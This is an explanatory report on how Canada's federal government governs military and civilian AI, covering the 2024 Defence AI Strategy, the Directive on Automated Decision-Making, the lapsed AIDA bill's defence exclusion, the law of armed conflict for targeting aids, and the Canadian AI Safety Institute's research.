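# Military and civilian AI governance in Canada's federal government

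## The defence and civilian bodies that govern federal AI

No single law or regulator governs artificial intelligence (AI) across Canada's federal government. The Department of National Defence (DND), the Canadian Armed Forces (CAF) and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) are responsible for AI in defence and signals intelligence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the Treasury Board Secretariat and, since 2025, a Minister of Artificial Intelligence handle most of the rest, including the rules for departments, research funding and the national strategy. These bodies answer to different ministers and follow different strategies, so it takes some effort to determine which rules apply to a given military system.

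### Who answers to whom

The Department of National Defence (DND), the Canadian Armed Forces (CAF) and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) all answer to the Minister of National Defence. DND's *2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026) lists David McGuinty as minister. DND is a civilian-led department that supports the military with policy, money, equipment and research, and its senior official is a deputy minister. The CAF is the military itself, under the Chief of the Defence Staff. CSE, the signals intelligence and cyber security agency, is separate from both. An archived DND briefing, *Overview of Level 1 Organizational Mandates and Priorities*, lists CSE as an external partner of DND's digital branch, alongside the Treasury Board Secretariat and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED).

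On the civilian side, the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, sets management rules for federal departments. Its Secretariat, which answers to the President of the Treasury Board, drafts and maintains those rules. One of them, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, binds departments that use automated systems in administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect a person's rights, privileges or interests, such as those about benefits or security clearances. ISED, the industry department under the Minister of Industry, houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which researches the risks of advanced AI and has no regulatory role.

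Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, has no department of his own and works through ISED. His public work is civilian. For example, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026) reports that he launched free AI courses for students and teachers in September 2026. McGuinty, not Solomon, is responsible for targeting tools and military drones. The Prime Minister also has a new council that advises on AI but directs no department. *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI* (Kervin, 2026) describes it as a mix of researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders.

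DND and the CAF are legally separate, though people in Ottawa often speak of them as one "Defence Team" and they more or less work as one day to day. The National Defence Act, under which both exist, gives the Chief of the Defence Staff control and administration of the forces, under the minister's direction, and the government issues its orders to the forces through that officer. The deputy minister runs the department but does not command military personnel.

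The Treasury Board writes its policies for departments. DND is a department but the CAF, strictly speaking, is not, so a rule may clearly bind the civilian half of a joint AI project while people argue over whether it binds the military half. Because DND and the CAF are separate, a civilian official in charge of AI at DND can write guidance and supply tools, but an order on how troops use them must come down the military chain of command. This is presumably why both the deputy minister and the Chief of the Defence Staff signed the defence AI strategy.

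The main dates run as follows:

- 2017: Ottawa launches the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a programme for AI research and talent under the research organisation CIFAR and three national institutes.
- 2019: The Treasury Board issues the Directive on Automated Decision-Making.
- 2022: The government introduces the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed law on private-sector AI, as part of Bill C-27.
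- March 2024: DND and the CAF release their joint Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Defence AI Strategy).
- November 2024: The government creates CAISI.
- January 2025: AIDA lapses when the parliamentary session ends.
- 4 June 2026: Prime Minister Mark Carney launches AI for All, the current national AI strategy.

The defence strategy was published while the civilian programme was still changing. It lists the Directive and the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy among the policies it aligns with, but it predates CAISI and AI for All and mentions neither. AI for All, the newer civilian strategy, is "silent" on security and military matters, according to *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (Network for Strategic Analysis, 2026). *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026) describes a ten-year plan for AI across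 the economy, and the minister's message that opens ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is about a heart-murmur application in Halifax and a company that maps farm soil.

### The Defence AI Strategy of 2024

Bill Matthews, then deputy minister, and General Wayne Eyre, then Chief of the Defence Staff, announced the strategy on 7 March 2024. In their *DM/CDS Message* (Matthews and Eyre, 2024), they called it the first of its kind for DND and the CAF. The strategy (Department of National Defence, 2024) commits both institutions to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030 but sets no precise test for that term. Its vision is trusted AI that gives Canada an advantage in battle, lets its forces work with allied ones, and makes the department's office work more efficient. Much of the urgency comes from the allies. Eyre and Matthews warned that Canada must be able to sense, decide and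 act at the pace AI allows, or lose credibility as a fighting force.

The strategy defines AI broadly, as a computer's capability to do things people normally associate with human cognition, such as reasoning and learning. It discusses generative AI, which produces text and images, but excludes general AI, meaning a system that could do any cognitive task as well as a person, on the ground that even the most advanced AI of the day was "narrow". Read literally, its commitments would not cover a system that its owners regarded as general, which is an odd exclusion for a plan that runs to 2030.

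In the document, the Department of National Defence (DND) acknowledged that AI work across the department and the Canadian Armed Forces (CAF) was "fragmented", with each command and each environment (the military's word for the army, navy and air force) working separately. It reported that no roadmap existed to coordinate or govern the spending, and that data was often unavailable because the people who held it would not share it. Members of the forces with AI skills had said their specialism was bad for their careers, and some left or moved to the reserves as a result.

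Two examples in the strategy indicate how far the technology had developed. In the more ambitious one, defence scientists took three years of sensor data from four systems aboard navy ships, including the propulsion diesel engine and the gearbox. They grouped the readings into five-minute steps, used repair logs to confirm when failures had happened, and trained autoencoders on the result. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, and a reading it reproduces badly is a sign of something unusual. The system could predict the need for a repair up to a week ahead 75 percent of the time, though it also raised false alarms. The other example was a chatbot that answered questions about military dress policy. Its developers reported over 90 percent accuracy, but it had run only in test environments. Neither example is close to the battlefield uses that worry people,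 which suggests that in 2024 the governance problem still lay mostly ahead.

The plan has five lines of effort: fielding AI capabilities, change management, ethics and safety, talent and training, and partnerships. Fielding is to start with military operations and with office systems that help rebuild the forces' numbers and readiness. For change management, the two institutions undertook to include data and software costs in project budgets from the start and to take a "no-blame approach" to early failure. The ethics line requires project teams to justify and document any use of AI to augment human judgement, and to deal with bias and security at every stage from design to decommissioning. The ideas for talent include technical reserves and short exchanges with industry. The partnerships line covers allies, universities, companies and other federal departments, and DND wants to develop and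 share AI tools with those departments.

The diagnosis is fragmentation, and the obvious cure is central control. But the Department of National Defence also wanted decisions about AI made "at the lowest appropriate level", so that local commanders and managers could experiment. As a compromise, a central body designs the processes for adopting AI and local leaders choose among them. This could work well, but it depends on the central processes existing before the local experiments multiply. The same dependence applies to defence uses that the strategy concedes may fall outside Treasury Board policy, for which the senior heads of DND and CAF branches are to work out guidance among themselves.

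The Department of National Defence's AI strategy has one firm statement on weapons. It allows minimal human involvement for low-risk uses, but applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". In ordinary usage this means that a person has to approve an action before the machine carries it out, a stricter standard than letting someone watch and intervene. The department did not define the phrase, so it is unclear how much the person must know about the target, how long they must have to think, or whether approving a list drawn up by software would count. This matters for a military that works so closely with allies, and the strategy notes that AI-derived information from partners will need checking against Canadian law and policy.

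The sentence is also a guiding principle in a policy document, so the department and the forces could change it without Parliament's approval. An outside commentary in Policy Options (2025) called for a firmer commitment, urging Carney to declare that Canada will not use AI-assisted weapons that can select and attack people without a human decision. That declaration would be unnecessary if the strategy's sentence had settled the matter as national policy. The commentary also called for weapon vendors to give event logs and records of model versions to independent reviewers when something goes wrong.

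### What the department has delivered

The strategy promised an AI centre, ethics principles, a risk framework, a governance model and an implementation directive with responsibilities and timelines. Its conclusion also promised a staged implementation plan with milestones and performance indicators, but it is unclear whether the directive and the plan were to be one document or two. The strategy also promised an assessment of how mature defence AI was, as a baseline for measuring progress.

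There is little public evidence of delivery, and most of it comes from the Department of National Defence (DND) itself, in its *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* (2025) and a short article, *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (5 June 2026). The centre's opening date comes from *Militarizing AI*, a commentary by Simpson, Paquette and colleagues for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

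| Promise | Public record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defence AI centre | Kept. Simpson and colleagues date its opening to 29 July 2024. |
| Ethics principles | Probably kept. The Department of National Defence reported in 2025 that a "Defence AI Ethics Framework" guided its AI work, but did not list the principles alongside. |
| Risk framework | Unclear. In June 2026 the Department of National Defence credited the centre with "responsible AI frameworks" and listed stronger risk management as an area of focus. |
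| Governance model | Unclear. The same article mentions "established governance" and also governance frameworks that the centre was still developing. |
| Implementation directive and plan | No public document shows either. |
| Maturity assessment and indicators | No public document shows a result. |

Only the DND/CAF Artificial Intelligence Centre is beyond doubt. It follows the model of the Joint AI Center, which the United States set up in 2018, and the Defence AI Centre, which Britain set up in 2022. Its job is to advise on AI projects across the Defence Team, spread tools and training, and stop branches from duplicating each other's work. According to the Department of National Defence (DND), the centre and the department's programme for outside innovators delivered prototypes in cyber defence, autonomous systems, and digital command and control during 2024-25. By June 2026 the centre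 also had an AI Project Inventory, a direct response to the fragmentation of 2024. Nobody can oversee systems they do not know about, but DND has said little publicly about what the inventory contains.

An unpublished plan may well exist. The Department of National Defence tells its staff to look for guidance on the centre's internal SharePoint site, so much of the promised material could be in use there without being public. That may be enough for running projects, but it leaves Parliament and the public with no baseline or milestones for judging progress toward the 2030 goal, which is less than four years away.

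The strategy assigned the implementation plan and the governance model to the Digital Transformation Office, which no longer exists. On 1 May 2024, less than two months after the strategy's launch, Ross Ermel took charge of a new Digital Services Group, which inherited the mandates of that office and of the Chief Information Officer. His titles in the archived briefing are Assistant Deputy Minister (Digital Services) and Defence Chief Digital Officer. The group was at least the second part of the Department of National Defence to be responsible for AI in a few years. In 2021 the department had an Assistant Deputy Minister for Data, Innovation and Analytics, Stephen Burt, with a budget of about $16 million.

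The Digital Services Group is still responsible for AI. The Department of National Defence's *What we do* lists AI among the group's areas, and the AI Centre is part of the group. The programme of the *AI in Defence Conference* (2026), held that February, names Lidia Korczynska, Director of Data Policy and Digital Innovation, as the official below the top level who leads data, AI and information management activities for the Defence Team. The briefing that names Ermel is old, so it is better evidence about the office than about who holds it in December 2026.

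The group had 4,265 employees and a budget of $718 million, but reported in that briefing that it lacked the resources to maintain essential systems, including pay and cyber security. The Department of National Defence put the shortfall at roughly $200 million a year, plus another $100 million a year for foundations such as secure cloud computing. AI is in the group's mandate but not among its top issues, which list 5G, quantum and cyber as the unfunded technologies. According to the 2024 strategy, AI would fail without funded data and infrastructure. If the briefing is a fair guide, the group responsible for AI was short of money for both.

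### Outside reaction

The first published reactions were lukewarm. Five days after the launch, Griffiths (2024), in *The CAF and AI* on the *Canadian Naval Review*'s website, doubted that Canada could still keep pace with its allies. Griffiths judged the plan for an AI centre "better late than never" and questioned whether the strategy's language was inspirational or merely aspirational. The piece was short and lacked detail, but its criticism of the delay was reasonable, since the strategy itself presented the American and British centres as models.

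Simpson and colleagues, writing after the centre had opened, were less critical of DND and saw the new centre as the best evidence that defence was serious about AI. They were more critical of the country, complaining that commercial, social and university interests drive Canada's national AI effort, with the military side an "afterthought". They also reported that some critics attribute the CAF's difficulty in absorbing AI more to its structure, history and culture than to any lack of technology. They were more hopeful about funding, quoting Robert Engen, a military researcher who had seen a draft of the strategy for a 2023 study and thought DND had solid ways of funding AI projects with universities and industry.

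By August 2025 the debate had shifted to delivery. Salt (2025), in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence*, a paper that grew out of a conference of officials, officers and companies, called the centre "an excellent first step" but warned against treating it as the end of the work. Salt's most useful argument is that clear guidelines on responsible use would spare commanders from having to decide for themselves whether a particular use of AI meets accepted standards. The strategy had promised something similar seventeen months earlier with its ethics principles and risk framework, so either the guidance was not finished or it had not reached the people who needed it.

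Neither DND nor the CAF appears to have replied publicly to any of these critics. DND came closest in the June 2026 article, where it agreed that scattered AI projects had needed stronger coordination and presented the centre as the solution. The article gives no date for an implementation plan and does not mention AI for All, which Carney had launched the day before.

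## Where civilian AI rules stop at the military

Ottawa has written two main sets of civilian rules for AI. AIDA would have applied to companies, but it never became law. Federal departments have had to comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since April 2020. Neither extends to military operations, but their limits differ, and an ordinary office tool can be covered or not depending on who in the Defence Team uses it.

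### What AIDA would have required

The government tabled AIDA in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy and data. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* described it as a first step towards a new regulatory system. AIDA would have covered firms that designed, developed, supplied or ran AI systems in interprovincial or international trade. A firm would first have had to work out whether its system was "high-impact". If it was, the firm would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether its measures worked, keep records, publish a plain-language description, and notify the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm.

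The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so firms could not tell from the text whether it covered them. Members of the House of Commons industry committee asked for the full text of amendments that the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had only outlined, and he sent them a draft in November 2023 (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023). The draft listed classes of high-impact system, including those that firms use for hiring and promotion.

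The bill's enforcement powers would have been fairly strong. According to the Library of Parliament, the minister could have ordered a firm to stop using or offering a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the system created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill provided for significant monetary penalties, and for fines or prison terms for offences. The minister could also have designated an AI and Data Commissioner to help run the regime.

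Section 3 of AIDA excluded the military in two steps. Subsection 3(1), which Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) reproduces, excluded every "government institution" as the Privacy Act defines the term. That definition covers DND, the CAF, CSE and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), along with most other federal bodies. On its own, subsection 3(1) would have exempted anything the military itself did with AI.

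Subsection 3(2) excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the director of CSIS or the chief of CSE. Subsection 3(1) already excluded their institutions, but not the companies that worked for them. Without subsection 3(2), a company building a targeting system for the army under the minister's direction or control would have had the same duties as for a tool that ranks job applicants. Subsection 3(2) also let the cabinet add the heads of other federal or provincial bodies by regulation.

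It is unclear how far "direction or control" would have reached, because the bill lapsed before any regulator or court had to decide. A system that a company built under contract to DND's specification would clearly have qualified. A company that sold the same image-recognition software to DND and to mining firms would presumably have kept its duties for the commercial version. A start-up that funded its own drone-guidance research in the hope of a defence contract might have been covered by the bill until DND took charge of the project.

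### The argument over the defence exclusion

Dan Albas, a Conservative MP, attacked the exemptions in the House of Commons in November 2022, saying the government was holding companies accountable while "giving itself the ultimate loophole" (openparliament.ca, 2022). He objected mainly to a power that would have let the cabinet exempt further public bodies without returning to Parliament.

The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, was more concerned with the agencies named in the bill. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, reported that the Assembly called the exemption of National Defence, CSIS and CSE "chilling". The Assembly also feared that AI would worsen racial and ethnic profiling, and it objected to the lack of an independent commissioner. Profiling is more of a concern in domestic intelligence and security work than on the battlefield, and the exclusion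 covers both because it is defined by agency rather than by weapon.

Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition that follows national security law, and Catherine Gribbin, a legal adviser at the Canadian Red Cross, also opposed the exclusion as witnesses at the industry committee. The civil liberties objection is that a company could supply a security agency with surveillance or analysis tools without any of the duties it would have for a civilian product, even though such tools can do far more damage to the people they misidentify. Another objection comes from the law of armed conflict, the Red Cross's field. That law binds a state and its forces when they fight, but it gives a software company very little guidance on how to test a product years earlier. Requiring developers to assess and record risks could have given military lawyers better evidence.

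There are still serious arguments for the exclusion. AIDA would have made firms publish descriptions of their high-impact systems, and a useful description of a classified sensor might help an adversary evade it. The industry minister could also have ordered a firm to withdraw a system that troops were relying on, an odd power for a civilian regulator to have in wartime. The military already has its own law on the use of force, with its own lawyers and punishments. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body supplies or uses them. Its preamble describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

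I̶n my view these arguments support a narrower exclusion than the one in the bill.

Secrecy can justify waiving publication, but not risk assessment or record-keeping. The argument from military law supports exempting weapons, but it doesn't extend to recruitment software. The European comparison is weaker than it looks because the EU bases its exemption on a system's purpose, while AIDA would have based it on who directed the system. AIDA would have exempted a contractor's scheduling tool for military dental clinics simply because the Minister of National Defence was in charge of it. Under the EU's wording, the supplier would at least have had to argue that the tool was exempt.

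### What the Directive covers

The Directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board to departments, so it creates no offences. If a department ignores it, the Board can use any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. Its central requirement is that a department complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, based on how much the decision could affect people and how reversible the effects are.

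The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets stricter obligations for systems at higher levels. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A Level III system needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. From Level II upwards, the department must either have a qualified expert review the system and publish the review or a summary of it, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Level IV requires at least two experts, and CSE staff are among those eligible, so an agency in the defence portfolio may review civilian systems.

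Departments must also test for bias, tell people that a machine is involved, explain decisions and offer any available recourse. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to test it and to have outside auditors review it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of draft amendments, proposed stronger requirements for human involvement at the top two levels. People would have to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and be able to override them, and the department would have to document the overrides. The amendments are more precise about what a person must do before the government refuses someone a benefit than DND has been about the "human in the loop" for lethal force.

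The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies only to administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's June 2025 *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions for a system to be covered. A department must use the system, and the system must date from after 1 April 2020 or have changed significantly since then. It must also make or support an administrative decision, replace or assist human judgement, and be in real use. A pilot counts as real use if its results affect real people, but research does not.

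Much military use of AI fails at least one of these conditions. The navy's engine-failure predictor in the Defence AI Strategy did not affect anyone's legal rights, and the dress-policy chatbot had run only in tests. Personnel systems are more likely to qualify. In the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Catherine Luelo, then the government's chief information officer, told deputy heads that the Directive now covered internal services such as hiring, performance management and employee security screening.

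The 2021 version of the Directive stated that it did not apply to national security systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021). The 2023 version has no such sentence, but these systems are still excluded through a parent rule, the Policy on Service and Digital. The 2025 guide describes the Secretariat's direction on them as "evolving". It advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to meet every requirement except those that could reasonably be expected to injure national security, and it notes that departments can sometimes publish an impact assessment. This advice is sensible and close to what a narrower AIDA exclusion might have looked like, but it is not binding. A security-screening tool at DND could therefore come under the Directive because of the 2023 amendments but be excluded because it runs on a national security system, and DND could then follow most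 of the rules voluntarily.

The guide states that the "Canadian Armed Forces is not subject to the directive". The CAF does not meet the definition of a department in the Financial Administration Act, whereas DND is on the Act's list of departments. The Secretariat has settled, at least for this rule, the argument about whether a Treasury Board policy binds the military half of the Defence Team.

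The Department of National Defence acknowledged in its 2024 strategy that "some DND/CAF use cases may fall outside the policy" of the Treasury Board Secretariat. "Some use cases" is an understatement, because the Directive does not cover any of the CAF. The department also expected the gap between AI and the laws and policies that cover it to "widen further". A generous reader could take the strategy's listing of the Directive as a promise that the CAF will follow it voluntarily, but the wording does not require the CAF to do so.

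### A hiring tool, a promotion tool and a targeting aid

The table shows how the rules work together for three hypothetical systems: software that DND buys to shortlist applicants for civilian jobs, the same software when the CAF uses it to rank corporals for promotion, and a program that a contractor builds for the CAF to suggest targets from drone video. The AIDA column assumes that the bill had passed with its exclusions intact.

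| Hypothetical system | AIDA | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| DND civilian hiring tool | DND exempt; vendor exempt for work under the minister's direction or control | Applies |
| CAF promotion tool | CAF exempt; vendor exempt on the same condition | Does not bind the CAF |
| Contractor's targeting aid | CAF exempt; contractor exempt on the same condition | Does not bind the CAF or the contractor |

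The hiring tool is the easiest to classify, because the Treasury Board's guide gives résumé screening as an example of a system the Directive covers. If DND's assessment put the tool at Level II, the department would have to publish the assessment, test the tool for bias, obtain an expert review and tell applicants about the software. These duties would apply even if a manager chose from the shortlist, since the Directive also covers software that only assists an official.

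If the same software ranked a corporal too low, the corporal would have none of these protections under the Directive, even though the stakes may be just as high and the corporal may work beside a civilian who has them. The corporal could still use the Canadian Human Rights Act and the military grievance process, but these mostly help after something has gone wrong, and a corporal who does not know that software was involved may never complain. It is less clear whether the Directive applies if DND's civilian Digital Services Group runs the software for the CAF. The CAF is probably still the user, because military authorities make the promotion decision, but one could argue that a department is using it.

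The targeting aid falls outside the Directive for three reasons. The CAF is not a department, the program would almost certainly count as a national security system, and a strike is not the kind of decision about a client that the Treasury Board had in mind. If the CAF counted as a department, the Directive would therefore cover the promotion tool but probably not the targeting aid.

### What governs the targeting aid

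The targeting aid is still subject to the law of armed conflict, which applies to any attack, whatever technology the attacker uses. Forces may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. They must not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians. Many of these rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which Canada has ratified. The rules bind Canada as a state, and CAF members can be prosecuted for war crimes.

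This is the most binding layer, but it regulates the attack more than the software. If the program mistook a bus for a troop carrier, the legal question would be whether the commander acted reasonably on the information available. The law doesn't set an error rate above which a commander must stop trusting a program, or say how long a commander must spend checking its suggestions. The treaties leave these questions, which matter most for AI, largely to judgement.

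Article 36 of the same protocol requires an earlier legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds Canada, but Canada conducts its own reviews, chooses its own method and need not publish the results. It is also debatable whether a program that only suggests targets is a "means or method of warfare". If military lawyers decided that it was ordinary software, it could reach the field without an Article 36 review. A system that learns or receives frequent updates may need a new review each time its behaviour changes, which would be difficult under a procedure that states designed with shells and missiles in mind.

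Rules of engagement are orders that tell troops when and how they may use force. They can be stricter than the law, so a commander could forbid strikes based only on the program's suggestion. Troops must obey them or risk punishment under military law. But the chain of command can change them between operations, and they are usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any such restriction exists. DND's strategy lists rules of engagement and the targeting cycle (the staff process for selecting, approving and assessing targets) among the instruments that new AI must comply with.

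NATO's principles of responsible use are the only item here that the allies wrote specifically for military AI. The allies adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles are a political commitment that no court or penalty enforces, although they may influence what allies ask of one another's equipment. Only general rules, not AI-specific ones, are therefore binding for the targeting aid. The contractor's obligations would mostly come from its contract with DND.

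### Bills since AIDA

No federal bill tabled by December 2026 appears to replace AIDA. The national strategy, AI for All, signalled targeted laws instead of a standalone AI statute, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. Two such bills followed within days of the strategy's launch. The Parliament of Canada's status pages, *C-34* (2026) and *C-36* (2026), listed both at second reading that summer, before any debate.

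Bill C-34 would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). A targeting aid is neither kind of service, so the bill would probably not cover it even without a defence exclusion. Canada also joined an AI safety declaration in the autumn, but the headline of Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026) questions what it can achieve without enforcement power. A declaration places no statutory duty on a contractor.

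Bill C-36 is closer to the old Bill C-27, but only to its privacy half. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* confirms that it contains no AI-specific legislation like AIDA. The application section of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) excludes government institutions covered by the Privacy Act, much as AIDA's subsection 3(1) did. It has no counterpart to AIDA's subsection 3(2), so it does not exempt a defence contractor merely because the Minister of National Defence directs its work. Elsewhere, the bill includes defence among the exceptions that let organisations disclose personal information to government institutions without consent.

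The missing exclusion would make a modest difference. Under the bill, the organisation that decides to collect personal information and sets the purpose is accountable for it, even when a service provider does the collecting. A contractor that processed job applications for DND would probably count as a service provider, leaving DND with the main responsibility under the Privacy Act. But a contractor that collected images of people to train a targeting system it hoped to sell would itself be accountable for them, like any other company. The bill's stated purpose is to protect personal information, which would not require the contractor to show that the system could distinguish soldiers from civilians.

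## What the civilian AI safety and research programmes offer defence

Ottawa pays civilian researchers to work out how to test AI, although no civilian law would make a contractor show that its targeting system can tell soldiers from civilians. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) funds much of that research. Under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the government has spent far longer building up the pool of researchers who can do it, and in AI for All, the national strategy of June 2026, it promised more money for both. Defence could benefit from all of this, though very little of it is intended for defence.

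### How CAISI works

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched CAISI in Montréal in November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes it as part of a $2.4 billion AI package in that year's budget. CAISI's share was $50 million over five years.

An office at ISED leads on policy and international work, and other organisations do the research. CIFAR runs a stream in which researchers propose their own projects. It received $27 million for this, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). The National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's research agency, runs a stream in which the government chooses the projects. CIFAR's funding leaves at most $23 million of the launch money for the NRC's projects and the ISED office together.

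Brooks also reported that the NRC stream would focus on government priorities "like cybersecurity and national security". This focus is the closest CAISI's original design comes to defence.

CAISI has no regulatory authority because its job is to fund research and inform policy (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). It can neither make a company hand over a model for testing nor stop DND from buying one. The council that guides the CIFAR stream had eleven members in February 2025, including its two co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis. The members came from the three national AI institutes, the NRC, CIFAR and the universities, and none represented a defence body.

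### What CAISI has produced

The fullest public account is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), which briefed AI minister Evan Solomon for questions in the House of Commons. In 2025 CIFAR awarded ten Catalyst grants, which typically pay $100,000 for up to a year, and set up two larger research networks, one on AI-generated evidence in the courts and one on bias against dialects. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts the total for the 12 projects at $2.4 million, about 9 percent of CIFAR's $27 million. That is a slow start, although a new research programme needs time to find good projects.

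Most of these projects are far from military use. Mila, in Montréal, is working on safeguards for companion chatbots. The Vector Institute in Toronto assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. The CIPHER project is building a tool to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation campaigns. It is probably the closest to a defence concern, because hostile states also run such campaigns.

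The NRC stream looks more promising for defence. It had started 13 projects by late 2025, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for testing models. A military that plans to use robots and agents would want to know the results. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada named no military partner for any of the 13.

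CAISI also tests models with its counterparts abroad through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, of which Canada is a founding member. It contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to tests led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Such tests matter because a model can behave well in English and badly in another language. The same problem would concern anyone using a language model on intercepted or captured documents, so this may be CAISI's most transferable work for defence so far.

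CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses and governments, as part of a wider effort to work with industry on safety research and testing. It also has a $1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, signed in July 2025, to fund research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

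More recently, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) has published guidance. Its first blog post, in July 2026, covered what evaluators should disclose about their tests. Later that year it published advice on how to keep AI agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes the advice as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. DND is free to adapt it too.

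The further $50 million in AI for All equals the launch budget, though ISED did not say over how many years the government would spend it. The money is for tracking emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". Published evaluations would help DND choose between commercial models. They would help less once the CAF had connected a model to classified data and an adversary was trying to fool it, because few results from tests under those conditions could be made public.

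### Links between CAISI and defence

No public agreement, project or testing arrangement links CAISI to DND, the CAF, CSE or Defence Research and Development Canada, which is DND's science organisation. Officials work in the same city and have probably spoken informally, and there could also be classified contact. But nothing on the public record requires CAISI to test models for the military or requires the military to request such tests.

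The nearest thing to a link is an agreement with the United Kingdom. In October 2026 the two governments renewed the partnership between their institutes, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says that they will share sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSE works with these partners, so it could well handle some of the reporting, though the Cabinet Office did not name it. If so, CAISI's most formal connection to Canadian intelligence would come from an agreement with a foreign government.

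Cohere is another point of contact. Vanguard, a Canadian defence magazine, reported that Cohere is working with the defence contractor Calian on AI for defence operations. Dave Ferris of Cohere said the aim was to "move beyond evaluation into real-world use". Nothing public connects this project to Cohere's safety agreement with CAISI. CAISI's findings about Cohere's models would be useful to a military buyer, but it is unclear whether CAISI could share them or whether DND would think to ask.

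Defence also pays for some research on AI risk. The Department of National Defence's *AI Threat Analysis and Policy Responses for Canadian Defence* records a $10,000 grant for a project on Canada's place in a global AI arms race. The project ran from December 2024 to December 2025. A typical CAISI Catalyst grant is ten times as large.

Canada could have arranged this differently. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The American counterpart, now also abbreviated CAISI, set up a national security testing taskforce in November 2024 with the Department of Defense as a member. Both are still civilian bodies. Canada has reasons to keep some distance from defence, since academics may be less willing to join a safety programme that also serves the military, and CIFAR's stream generally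 publishes its work. But the NRC stream already takes its priorities from the government, so a defence project would be much easier to arrange there.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the models in between

CAISI's research also doesn't match what DND planned for. CAISI exists to study the most advanced AI systems, while the 2024 defence strategy leaves out general AI and treats the rest as narrow, meaning tools for specific tasks such as classification and anomaly detection. Comparing human and machine intelligence, DND listed among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot learn across problems" and can recognise language but not understand it.

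The premise that all AI is narrow was shaky in March 2024 and is now out of date. When the strategy appeared, large language models could already translate, summarise and write code, and the department itself described generative AI as a way to solve complex problems. Two years later, ISED wrote in AI for All that a single foundation model (a large model that developers train once) can be adapted to thousands of tasks, from legal analysis to medical triage. Both documents are federal policy, but their descriptions of AI are hard to reconcile.

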